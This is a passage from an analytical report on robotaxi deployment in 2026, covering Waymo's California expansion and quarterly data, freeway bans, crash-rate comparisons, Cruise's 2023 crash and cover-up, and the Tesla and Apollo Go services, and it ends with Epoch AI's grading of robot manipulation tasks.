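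Waymo has added nine areas since mid-2025. Eight are outside California, and six are in Texas and Florida, which have required much less of driverless taxi companies. This fits the view that permit requirements influence where Waymo expands. But those six areas also get little snow, which may be why Waymo chose them.

### The August approval

In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, Huneycutt (2026), the CPUC's transport licensing manager, approved Waymo's largest expansion so far. The approval covers 18 counties, up from five, and lets Waymo charge for rides across much of the Bay Area and Los Angeles and in Sacramento and San Diego. It also adds a new vehicle, the Ojai van. The approved area is about 40,000 square miles and has 25 million residents, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

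Waymo accounted for 82 of the 266 days between the two approvals, and the CPUC for the other 184. Waymo took 68 days to file its application after the DMV approved the territory, compared with eight or nine days on the two previous occasions. CPUC staff then waited 93 days before asking for more information about how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo answered in two weeks, and the CPUC took another 91 days to decide.

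Two San Diego bodies objected. The city's transit authority feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys, and said this had happened in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. It also wanted local governments to have a say. The authority's taxi committee warned of lost jobs. Huneycutt rejected both protests without deciding whether the fears were justified, because staff could only check whether the safety plan met the existing rules. The CPUC had settled the question of local control years earlier, when it declined to give cities a veto. Waymo had support in the same process from 29 organisations and individuals, including groups for blind people and Mothers Against Drunk Driving.

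California therefore no longer debates public acceptance in individual applications. Unlike Toronto's council, which could ban delivery robots from the city's pavements, San Diego's transit authority could not keep Waymo off the streets. Opponents can still turn to the legislature or to the CPUC's separate proceeding on new rules for driverless services, which remained open in August.

Waymo said it would expand gradually (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo announces big CA service expansion across Bay Area, Los Angeles*, 2026). In October it added nearly 250 square miles within a week across five cities, three of them in California (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Before that, it served a little over 500 square miles in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and San Diego combined, according to Herger's table. Even if the whole October addition had been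 in California, Waymo would be serving about 2% of the area where it is now allowed to charge for rides.

### California's third quarter of 2026

According to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, companies with a Californian permit must report their rides, miles, waiting times and incidents every three months. Waymo claims confidentiality for parts of its reports, so the public versions have gaps. The table compares figures from Hubbard's summary of the July to September 2026 filing with those for the previous quarter. I calculated some of the earlier figures from the percentage changes Hubbard gives.

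| Measure | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | 28.2 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Empty miles per ride | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Remote assistance stops | about 138,000 | 161,824 |
| Remote assistance stops per 100 rides | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Collisions | 291 | 201 |
| Collisions per million miles | 10.3 | 6.0 |

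In the third quarter, Waymo drove 18% more miles but gave 3% fewer rides. About 85% of the extra 5.1 million miles had no rider aboard. Rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose to about 357,000 a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

But growth has slowed. Rides rose from about 2.7 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 3.7 million in the fourth, based on the requests and completion rates in Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. Over the next three quarters, they grew only 10%. Part of the 2025 jump was a recovery in Los Angeles, where protests had interrupted service that summer.

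Some empty driving is unavoidable, because a taxi has to reach its next customer. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) covers the first 14 million Californian trips, from August 2023 to December 2025. The share of miles with a passenger rose from 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55–57% from mid-2025. Empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to 2.8. Almost half of that improvement disappeared in the summer of 2026.

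Human-driven ride-hailing cars also travel without a paying passenger, for more than 40% of their miles according to an estimate Abdelhalim cites. By that estimate, Waymo was no worse than Uber or Lyft in the spring and somewhat worse in the summer. But Waymo pays for all of its empty miles, while Uber leaves that cost to its drivers.

Hubbard suggests that the increase may have come from Waymo adding cars faster than riders, sending cars into new territory, or distributing them badly while its freeway service was only partly restored. The public filing does not show where the empty miles were. If they were mostly in the new counties, Waymo was preparing to expand, but if they were mostly in San Francisco, it had too many cars there. Trip counts for each census tract would help to tell which, but Waymo redacts them.

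Remote staff helped the cars about once every 200 miles in both quarters. The number of times they helped per ride rose only because the cars drove further between rides. If the rate per mile stays constant, their work will grow in proportion to the distance the fleet drives.

The amount of labour is small, however. The 161,824 stops come to about 1,760 a day. If each took a person three minutes, which is a guess, that would be 88 hours of work a day across the state, or 11 full shifts, for about 44,000 rides. The real staff must be larger to cover the busiest moments, but even several times that number would be far fewer than the thousands of drivers needed for the same rides. Some of the help may also have been unnecessary, as Waymo suggested in a January 2026 filing about cars that stop in the road.

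### The freeway pauses

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones, and the company stopped the rides. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* says the recall report described more than a dozen such incursions. Freeway rides resumed in late July.

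On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November until the company proves that its cars can recognise construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar hazards. It has set no date for lifting the ban. Its spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the incursions had recurred despite the restrictions and corrective steps after May. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

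Construction zones are hard for a car that relies partly on a map, because workers change the road after it was mapped. They are also too common to be edge cases. At 65 mph a car covers about 29 metres a second, so it has little time to interpret a row of cones, and people may be working on foot behind them.

Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the police deal with that driver. Waymo's cars share the same software, so any car in the fleet could repeat one car's mistake, and the regulator has good reason to stop them all. One software update can also correct the whole fleet at once, but the November incidents showed that an update may not be enough.

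The first pause probably reduced Waymo's ridership. Weekly rides in California peaked at 330,400 in April, fell to about 315,000 in June, and averaged about 288,000 in July and August, 13% below the peak. They passed the April peak in September, when freeway access was coming back. This timing fits the pause well, but summer holidays may also have reduced demand, and ridership was still low in August even though freeway access had begun to return at the end of July.

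Losing the freeways should shorten the average trip, because people avoid long journeys on slow streets. The average did fall to 3.93 miles in the second quarter. In the third it rose to 4.25, above the 4.0 miles Hubbard reports for May, although freeway rides were paused for the first month. Something besides the pause was therefore changing the kind of trips people took, and Hubbard suggests that airport trips and a larger service area played a part.

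In November Waymo said it was still giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, about as many as it had reported for the whole service in May. The freeway ban seriously limits where Waymo can compete, especially for airport trips, but it applies to only part of the business.

### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

The agency that banned the cars from freeways called them an imminent hazard, while Waymo says they crash far less than people do. Sataua (2026) reports both claims in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Both can be true, because a car can crash less often overall and still have one dangerous flaw.

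According to Potter, Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers. The peer-reviewed evidence also comes from the company. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency, and compared its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same places, on the same kinds of road and in similar vehicles. Waymo's rate was lower for crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag opened, and crashes with serious injuries.

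The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be between 87% and 99%. Kusano and colleagues examined 11 types of crash, and none was significantly more common for Waymo. This pattern is plausible for a driver that does not get drunk, look at a phone or run red lights.

Matching by city and road type matters because Waymo's cars avoid much of the driving that kills people, such as driving on rural roads at night. A comparison with the national average would therefore overstate their safety. The matching cannot be perfect, since Waymo may still choose easier streets within a city. The human crash rate also depends on police records, which miss many minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many. Outsiders can check the crash reports but rely on Waymo for the mileage.

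The comparison ended ten months before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, so it cannot show whether the cars are safer than human drivers on freeways. It also does not cover the nine newest cities or the Ojai van.

Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers yet. The United States has recently had a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. By May 2026 Waymo had driven 170 million miles, in which human drivers would cause about two deaths at the national rate. A driver as dangerous as the average person would have about a 13% chance of driving that far without a death. A clear result will need several times as many miles.

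The CPUC's numbers, by contrast, count any contact, however slight, and include no human comparison. The drop from 291 collisions to 201 is too large to be chance alone, and the rate per mile is the lowest of the seven quarters reported in this format. Part of the improvement may come from the extra empty miles, when no passengers are opening doors into traffic. At the five places with the most collisions in late 2025, pick-ups and drop-offs accounted for 11 of the 26 collisions. But collisions per ride also fell, by about 29%, so the empty miles do not explain all of it.

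### Cars, fares and waiting

Herger's table lists a national fleet of at least 3,800 cars. In September the cars in California gave about 51,000 rides a day, or 24 each. If Waymo's roughly 1,700 other cars gave the rest of the half million weekly rides, each gave about 12 a day, half the California rate. These figures are rough because the fleet and ride totals are both minimums, but a difference that large probably reflects how new many of the other services are.

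A larger service area also needs more cars. If free cars are scattered at random with *d* per square mile, the nearest is on average 0.5/√*d* miles away in a straight line. Los Angeles had about 900 cars in 120 square miles. If a fifth of them were free, there would be 1.5 per square mile, and the nearest would be about 0.4 miles away. In Phoenix, with 500 cars in 350 square miles and the same share free, it would be more than 0.9 miles away. To halve the distance, Waymo would need four times as many free cars. Adding territory without adding cars therefore makes riders wait longer and cars drive farther empty to reach them.

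For now, this makes the new Californian permit less valuable than it looks. If only a tenth of the 40,000 square miles were worth serving, Waymo would need 30,000 cars, about eight times its present national fleet, to match its density in Los Angeles. It would need fewer than 6,000 to match its density in Phoenix.

Waymo is adding new cars slowly. It had about 300 Ojai vans in service in August, according to *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which describes them as more cost-effective than the Jaguars that make up most of the fleet. Waymo opened the vans to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles that month (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). It has not published what either vehicle costs.

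The car's cost per ride depends heavily on how much it is used. If a car costs $100,000 and lasts five years, it costs $2.28 a ride at 24 rides a day and $4.57 at 12. A human driver paid $20 an hour would cost $10 for a half-hour job, including the trip to the pick-up. The car itself could therefore be cheaper than a driver even at 12 rides a day, but Waymo must also pay for depots, cleaning, remote staff and the engineers who improve the software.

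Evidence on fares is limited. State of This City's *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026), a post on a local blog, reports fares 10–27% above Uber's and Lyft's and slightly longer waits. If that is roughly right, many riders choose Waymo even though it costs more and takes longer to arrive. Some value the privacy or the smoother driving, and some are probably trying a novelty. The higher fares would also mean that the savings on drivers have not yet reached customers.

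Abdelhalim found that by the end of 2025, a Waymo car in California spent about 18 minutes between dropping off one passenger and picking up the next, compared with an average of nearly 29 minutes over the whole period since 2023.

### Which constraint binds?

Driving skill does not seem to limit Waymo's growth on ordinary streets, where it gives half a million rides a week, its collision rate is falling, and remote help takes little labour per ride. Driving skill does limit it on freeways. A better car would end the DMV's ban there, whereas lifting the ban without improving the car would only put the hazard back on the road.

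Waiting for approval did hold Waymo back in San Diego, since it began admitting riders there 18 days after the CPUC's decision. The permit mattered less in the rest of the state. The area Waymo reports on to the CPUC stayed at 1,796 census tracts from the third quarter of 2025 until the August approval, but rides rose by more than half between that quarter and the second quarter of 2026. Waymo could therefore grow a great deal within its old boundaries, and it now has far more territory than its fleet can cover.

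In the parts of California Waymo already served, miles with no ride assigned rose by 50% in a quarter last summer while rides fell, so it seems to have had too many cars there. But it would need thousands more to serve much of the newly approved area. To reach a million rides a week at the present national average of about 19 rides a day per car, Waymo would need about 7,500 cars, roughly twice what it has.

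Unanswered requests would be a sign of too few cars, but Waymo completed 95–96% of the rides people requested in California in every quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker. This is weaker evidence of spare capacity than it appears, because someone who sees a 20-minute wait or a high fare in the app may book an Uber without making a request. Raising fares at busy times would also keep the completion rate high by driving customers away.

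Cost and demand are the hardest to separate. Fewer rides and more empty cars would normally point to weak demand, but a company that could provide rides cheaply could cut fares until its idle cars filled up. If Waymo charges more than Uber while its cars drive around empty, a lower fare might not cover the cost of cleaning, charging and remote help. Or Waymo might be keeping fares high to avoid long waits at busy times, when it is short of cars even if it has too many in the afternoon. Fares and completed rides by hour and district would show which explanation is right, but Waymo does not publish them.

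The second freeway ban is a partial test of whether the first caused the summer dip in rides. It began in November, after the summer holidays and with more territory open, so seasonal demand cannot explain a fall as it might for July. Waymo's fourth-quarter report is due at the CPUC on 1 February 2027. If rides keep growing without freeways, the summer dip probably had more to do with demand or the way Waymo spread its cars. A drop from mid-November would point to the freeway bans instead.

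## Cruise, Tesla and Apollo Go: other driverless taxi services

In August 2023 Cruise, a San Francisco company controlled by General Motors, won the same permission as Waymo to charge for driverless rides across the city. It lost that permission within eleven weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024. Tesla and the Chinese technology company Baidu are still expanding. But Tesla has only about a third as many taxis as Waymo, and Baidu's service, Apollo Go, has not fully returned to Wuhan, its largest city, since about 100 of its cars stopped in the road there in March 2026.

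### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing Market Street in San Francisco against the light when a car with a human driver hit her. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, ran over her and stopped. The human driver fled.

The Cruise software had wrongly classified the collision as an impact from the side. It therefore began to pull over, which is usually sensible after a minor crash because a stopped car blocks traffic. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

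The next day Cruise staff met federal, state and city officials and played them a video of the crash. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, the staff meant to rely on the video instead of describing the crash themselves, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing all of it. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, but nobody mentioned it at the meeting with California's DMV. The DMV said it had seen only the footage up to the car's first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first crash report to the federal road safety agency, and showed journalists a video that ended before it.

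On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC suspended the company's permission to carry passengers the same day. Cruise then stopped driverless operations in every city and recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds to such a collision. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report.

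### A failure of the car or a failure of trust

The dragging was a specific error in a very unusual situation, and Cruise had a software fix within five weeks. If the car's behaviour that night had been the only problem, the company might have returned to the streets within months.

Other evidence suggests that Cruise's car was less ready than Waymo's. In August 2023, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its taxis collided with a fire engine. The New York Times reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per car. A human-driven taxi that runs two shifts a day, seven days a week, needs nearly three drivers, so Cruise was saving only about half the labour. The newspaper also reported that staff stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles, whereas Waymo's remote staff now help its Californian cars about once every 200 miles. The two companies may count help differently, and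 the figures are three years apart, but a gap of at least forty times is too wide for definitions alone to explain.

The DMV's distrust of Cruise explains the speed and breadth of the suspension better than the car's behavior does. When Waymo's cars repeatedly entered freeway construction zones in 2026, the DMV barred them from freeways but left them on ordinary streets. The harm was smaller, since nobody was dragged under a car, but the DMV could also set a narrow limit because it thought it knew what the problem was. When it suspended Cruise, it had just accused the company of hiding the worst part of a crash, so it would have had trouble telling which lesser restrictions would be enough.

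California's suspension alone does not explain why Cruise never resumed driverless service, because it did not apply in Arizona or Texas. In 2024 Cruise returned to Phoenix, Dallas and Houston, but with people behind the wheel. On 10 December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the taxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016 and expected to save over $1 billion a year. Cruise's engineers moved to work on General Motors' driver-assistance systems.

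Because of the loss of trust, Cruise's service closed in October 2023 and the company fell behind Waymo. General Motors then decided not to pay for several more years of work on a car that still needed a lot of help.

### Tesla's cameras and its fleet

Waymo's cars carry laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, and they use a detailed map. Tesla's cars rely on cameras and a neural network trained on clips of human driving, many from customers' cars. Cameras are cheap, and Tesla already fits them to every car it sells. But the cars have to work out distances from images, with no laser to check the answer in glare or darkness.

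Tesla is the strongest candidate for an overhang in this field because, if this approach works, it could turn cars already on the road into taxis by sending them new software. Waymo has to buy and equip every taxi. If a million American Teslas were suitable and only 1% of their owners took part, Tesla would have 10,000 taxis, more than twice Waymo's national fleet.

Many Tesla owners use the company's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches. They often report long trips without touching the wheel. These trips are weaker evidence that the software is ready to drive unsupervised than they seem to the owner. If the software made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles (an invented figure), an owner who drives 13,000 miles a year would have to step in about once a year, and could reasonably conclude that the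 car drives itself. At the same rate, a fleet of 10,000 driverless taxis, each driving 100 miles a day, would make 100 such mistakes a day with nobody there to step in.

Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each carrying an employee as a safety monitor, usually in the passenger seat. It started a second service in the San Francisco Bay Area that summer with an employee at the wheel. Tesla gave its first Austin rides without a monitor in January 2026 and expanded them in June. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors.

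Since then the service has grown quickly. James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that unmonitored distance rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by 3 September. Fort Worth became the seventh city with unmonitored rides on 2 November, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Fort Worth was the first new city in about three months. 闫 (2026) counts eight cities on the same date in *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营*, a total that includes California. San Antonio followed a week later, according to a machine-written brief from DoNews, *特斯拉Robotaxi服务落地圣安东尼奥* (2026).

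On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not say whether the total includes miles with a monitor aboard or test miles from before the paid service began. If all 10 million miles were unmonitored, the cars drove about 100,000 miles a day between early September and early December, more than six times their pace in August. This is possible, since a fleet of 1,300 would need to average under 80 miles per car per day, but a good part of the total may be older, monitored miles.

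### What Tesla's crash reports show

By the middle of January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin to the federal road safety agency, nearly all with a monitor in the car. The news site Electrek estimated that the taxis had driven about 800,000 miles by then, which gives 17.5 crashes per million miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be from about 10 to 29 per million miles, allowing for chance alone.

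Waymo had 6 to 10 crashes per million miles in California in mid-2026. That count includes trivial contacts that the federal reports leave out, so the comparison, if anything, favors Tesla. Tesla's cars also had a person aboard to prevent crashes. On this evidence, Tesla's taxis crashed more often than Waymo's, though Waymo's early cars may also have crashed more often than its 2026 cars.

The reports give little information about who was at fault. Tesla asked the agency to withhold its descriptions of these crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders could not tell a taxi that hit a parked car from one that another driver hit at a red light. Waymo's descriptions are public. The January figures also predate nearly all of the unmonitored service, which matters most now.

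### The Cybercab and the missing release

The Cybercab is a two-seat Tesla with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla uses it as a taxi in Austin and Dallas and plans to start in Miami on 10 December 2026, according to Kothari. DoNews reports that there are more than 300 Cybercabs in Austin. Most of Tesla's other taxis are Model Ys, which are ordinary cars that a person can also drive.

Leaving out the controls saves parts and frees space, but it means nobody can get in and drive the car. A Model Y that cannot handle a junction can wait for an employee to drive it away, whereas somebody has to steer a Cybercab remotely or load it on to a truck. General Motors dropped a similar vehicle, the Cruise Origin, in 2024, because a modified ordinary car was cheaper to build and raised fewer regulatory questions. Tesla has said it may deliver Cybercabs to private customers by the end of the year. Dow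 (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, objects that buyers won't be able to use them. An owner can't take over from the software, so the car is only useful where Tesla lets it drive alone.

Tesla's driverless service has not expanded suddenly, most likely because the company did not yet trust the software to drive alone. That would make reliability the binding constraint until at least the summer of 2026. Cars are not in short supply, since millions of Teslas already have the cameras. The need for state permission explains the delay in California, but Texas law did not require a safety monitor when Tesla launched there, and Tesla still kept monitors in some Austin cars for more than a year.

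Tesla's city-by-city expansion supports the same conclusion. Software that could drive anywhere would not need a service area, yet Tesla, like Waymo, opens one district at a time. Part of the reason may be that a taxi service needs charging, cleaning and someone to collect broken-down cars. But those needs also weaken the case for a sudden expansion, because a software update can't meet them.

Using customers' cars would raise two further difficulties. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that cars with the older of its two common computers would need new hardware to drive unsupervised. Tesla would also probably be responsible for a crash if the car was carrying passengers without its owner, whereas an owner who is supervising is responsible in the first instance. Tesla would therefore need far better evidence than it needs now.

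None of this rules out a release in the next few years. Tesla's fleet has grown from about a dozen cars to more than 1,300 in under 18 months, by the crowd-sourced count Kothari cites, doubling about every two and a half months. Waymo grew much more slowly at that size. But Tesla put these taxis into service itself, mostly in two states with light rules, so its method so far resembles Waymo's, carried out faster. The overhang would begin with the first large group of private cars.

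### Apollo Go and the price of a car

Baidu's taxi service, Apollo Go, began charging for rides in Wuhan with nobody at the wheel in August 2022. Its sixth-generation taxi, the RT6, costs 204,600 yuan (about $30,000), 60% less than the previous model, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). In August 2025 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that the service had reached break-even per car in Wuhan, meaning that a car's fares cover its direct running costs. Apollo Go as a whole may still lose money, and companies calculate per-car break-even differently.

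The price of the car matters more in China than in the United States because fares are lower. Baidu does not publish its revenue per car, but its rival Pony.ai does. In February 2026, each of Pony.ai's newest cars in Shenzhen took 23 orders and earned 338 yuan (about $50) a day. Spread over five years, Baidu's RT6 costs 112 yuan a day, a third of that income. A $100,000 car would cost more per day than that income, even before charging and cleaning.

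By the usual measures, Apollo Go was close to Waymo a year ago. China Daily reported that it gave 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, 212% more than a year earlier, and had given 17 million rides of all kinds since the service began. By August 2026, Baidu (2026) reported more than 240 million fully driverless kilometres, or about 150 million miles.

Apollo Go's list of cities grew from 22 in October 2025 to 30 a year later, but its rides per quarter fell. Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) puts total rides at just over 23 million in August 2026, about 6 million more than nine months earlier. That is an average of 2 million a quarter, against 3.1 million in the third quarter of 2025. Both totals are rounded, but rounding can't account for a drop of a third. About half of those nine months came before the cars stopped in Wuhan, so the average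 does not show how far rides fell afterwards. According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), the cars covered about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, less than two thirds of what Waymo drove in California alone.

The 30 cities are at very different stages, so their number is a poor guide to the number of rides. Driverless Apollo Go cars have been available to Uber's customers in Dubai since August, as Leggett (2026) reports in *Uber launches Baidu’s fully driverless Apollo Go in Dubai*, and Baidu has since doubled the fleet there. Baidu only began road tests in London in July, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time as Baidu's Apollo Go begins* (2026).

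### What city governments control

A Chinese city decides whether a company may run cars without a safety driver, which roads they may use, whether it may charge for rides, and how many cars it may add. According to 虎嗅网, each of these decisions affects the company's revenue or costs in that city. Permission to charge creates revenue, and permission to remove the safety driver cuts the largest expense. Permission to add cars lets the company spread the cost of its depots and staff over more rides.

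Wuhan was generous on all four, and Apollo Go's service area there grew to about 3,000 square kilometres. The central government also encouraged cities to compete for this work, and in 2024 it chose 20 of them, including Wuhan, to pilot projects that link cars to roadside equipment and shared computing. Local officials therefore stood to gain from a large driverless fleet, unlike San Diego's transit authority, which tried to stop Waymo's expansion.

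Support of this kind can start a service quickly, but it doesn't guarantee demand elsewhere. Baidu reported that driverless orders in Shenzhen rose about 170% between the second and third quarters of 2026. It did not publish how many cars it had there, so outsiders can't tell whether each car became busier or Baidu added more. 虎嗅网 warns that after a fleet covers the busiest districts, a new car may mostly take orders away from existing ones.

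### The night the cars stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars began to stop in the middle of Wuhan's main roads, some on elevated ring roads. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026) reports that 80 to 100 cars stopped and that there were several rear-end collisions. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Another told reporters that the car's emergency button kept cutting off and that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Police reported no injuries and said their preliminary finding was a system failure.

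The cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, 数智研究社 reports. Each car then stopped where it was, which its designers had chosen as the safest response. That is probably right for one car on a quiet street, but it was dangerous when 100 cars did it at the same time on fast roads. The staff who were supposed to help the passengers also faced every request at once.

Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still, while Baidu's cars stayed where they were instead of moving to the side. Both companies' cars could handle ordinary driving for thousands of miles at a time. The failures concerned what a car does after something has gone wrong, and an average crash rate measures very little of that.

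Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service the next day. China also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits for several months, which affected Baidu's competitors. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that approvals resumed in July, and *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) describes a Shenzhen test licence for another company, Momenta, as one of the first signs. California had punished Cruise but let Waymo continue, whereas in China a fault in one company's servers can delay other companies for months.

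A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to reach a safe state using only its own systems when its connection or remote help fails. This would be demanding for companies that rely on remote assistance, because their cars would have to be able to leave a fast road by themselves. The rule would also remove the reported cause of the Wuhan failure.

Apollo Go cars reappeared in three outer districts of Wuhan in August. 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) found that people could get a ride in one district, the Economic Development Zone, but waited a long time without success in another. The company had still not publicly explained the failure. In November, local officials said the cars in the Economic Development Zone were doing road tests to prepare for a phased return, so the August rides were not a full restart.

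Baidu still makes large public claims about safety. In November Li told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). With 150 million driverless miles, Baidu has enough data for a comparison like the one Kusano and colleagues made for Waymo. That comparison could support the claim about crashes, but it would miss most of the harm in Wuhan, which was to traffic and to passengers who could not get help.

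王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, reported in June that some people in Wuhan were calling for the service's return. They may care more about cheap rides than about one bad evening. Wuhan's taxi drivers, who complained in 2024 that the cars were taking their income, probably disagree.

### The three services compared

| | Cruise | Tesla | Apollo Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving skill | Needed frequent help, and misjudged a rare collision badly | Needed monitors until 2026; early crash rate above Waymo's | Long driverless record, but cars could not cope without the cloud |
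| Cost | About 1.5 operations workers per car | Cheap sensors and cars; running costs unpublished | $30,000 car; fares covered direct costs in Wuhan |
| Permission | Lost in California after 11 weeks | Easy in Texas and Florida; still a driver in California | Generous in Wuhan until the 2026 suspension |
| Public trust | Regulators concluded that it had misled them | Little public evidence on crashes | Cause of the failure unpublished; some riders want it back |

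Tesla is the clearest example of driving skill limiting a service, because in Texas it had cars and permission from the start and still kept people in them to supervise. Apollo Go most clearly shows how permission can be the limit. It had a cheap car, willing officials and enough riders to cover its direct costs, but a failure on one evening closed the service in its largest city for about four months.

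Permission depended partly on the other three, though. Officials gave it readily to Cruise and Baidu and withdrew it after a car failed, so a company that improves its handling of rare emergencies also protects its permits. Openness about the failure matters too, but we can't tell from these cases how much. Cruise hid the dragging and never again carried a paying passenger in a driverless car. Baidu has not published its explanation either, but it is returning to Wuhan in stages, with the support of a city that wants the service.

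## Warehouse and household robots

Robots in warehouses and homes usually have to pick things up, which is much harder to do reliably than avoiding contact, as driverless taxis and pavement robots try to do. In Amazon's fleet, for example, arms that can grasp a product or parcel made up less than 1% of the robots in October 2026. The company had more than a million robots, most of which carry things about, but only a few thousand such arms, according to 虎嗅网.

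Amazon got its carrying robots by buying Kiva Systems in 2012. Kiva's low machines drive under a set of shelves, lift it and bring it to a worker, who picks out the item. Amazon says robots play a role in 75% of its orders, but BTW Media's *Amazon robotics at one million machines* cautions that this is not a 75% autonomy rate, because a person may still pick, check and pack an order that a robot helped carry.

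### Why moving is easier than grasping

According to Epoch AI, a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. For example, a robot 60 cm wide has 30 cm to spare on each side in a corridor 120 cm wide, while a gripper that opens to 12 cm has only 2 cm to spare on each side of a glass 8 cm across. If position errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the gripper misses about 5% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2 cm, it misses almost a third of the time. The driving robot practically never touches a wall in either case.

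A robot that handles objects also has to control how hard it pushes, and an object may slip, bend or drag its neighbours along. Simulators reproduce driving better than contact, so practice in simulation helps less with grasping. Some handling errors, such as dropping and breaking a glass, also can't be corrected a moment later the way a small drift in driving can.

### Epoch AI's grades

For its 2026 survey, Epoch AI chose 14 tasks in industry, the home and navigation. It looked for tasks that matter economically, use skills other jobs need, and have been attempted by robots often enough for a fair assessment. For each task, it considered the best-performing autonomous robot of any shape, excluding machines that follow a script or that a person steers. It then assessed reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and gave the task one of five grades.

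| Grade | Industry | Home | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production: commercial use with proven value | Picking items of varying weight and fragility | | Underwater inspection |
| Pilot: real use in a limited area | | | Delivering food; carrying a person through a building |
| Validated in the lab: most of the task works under controlled conditions | Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | |
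| Significant limits in the lab: separate skills with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish | |
| Early research: only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | |

All the household tasks are still at the laboratory stage, while all the navigation tasks have at least reached a pilot. Industrial tasks range from the lowest grade to the highest, so a factory or warehouse setting does not by itself make a task easy.

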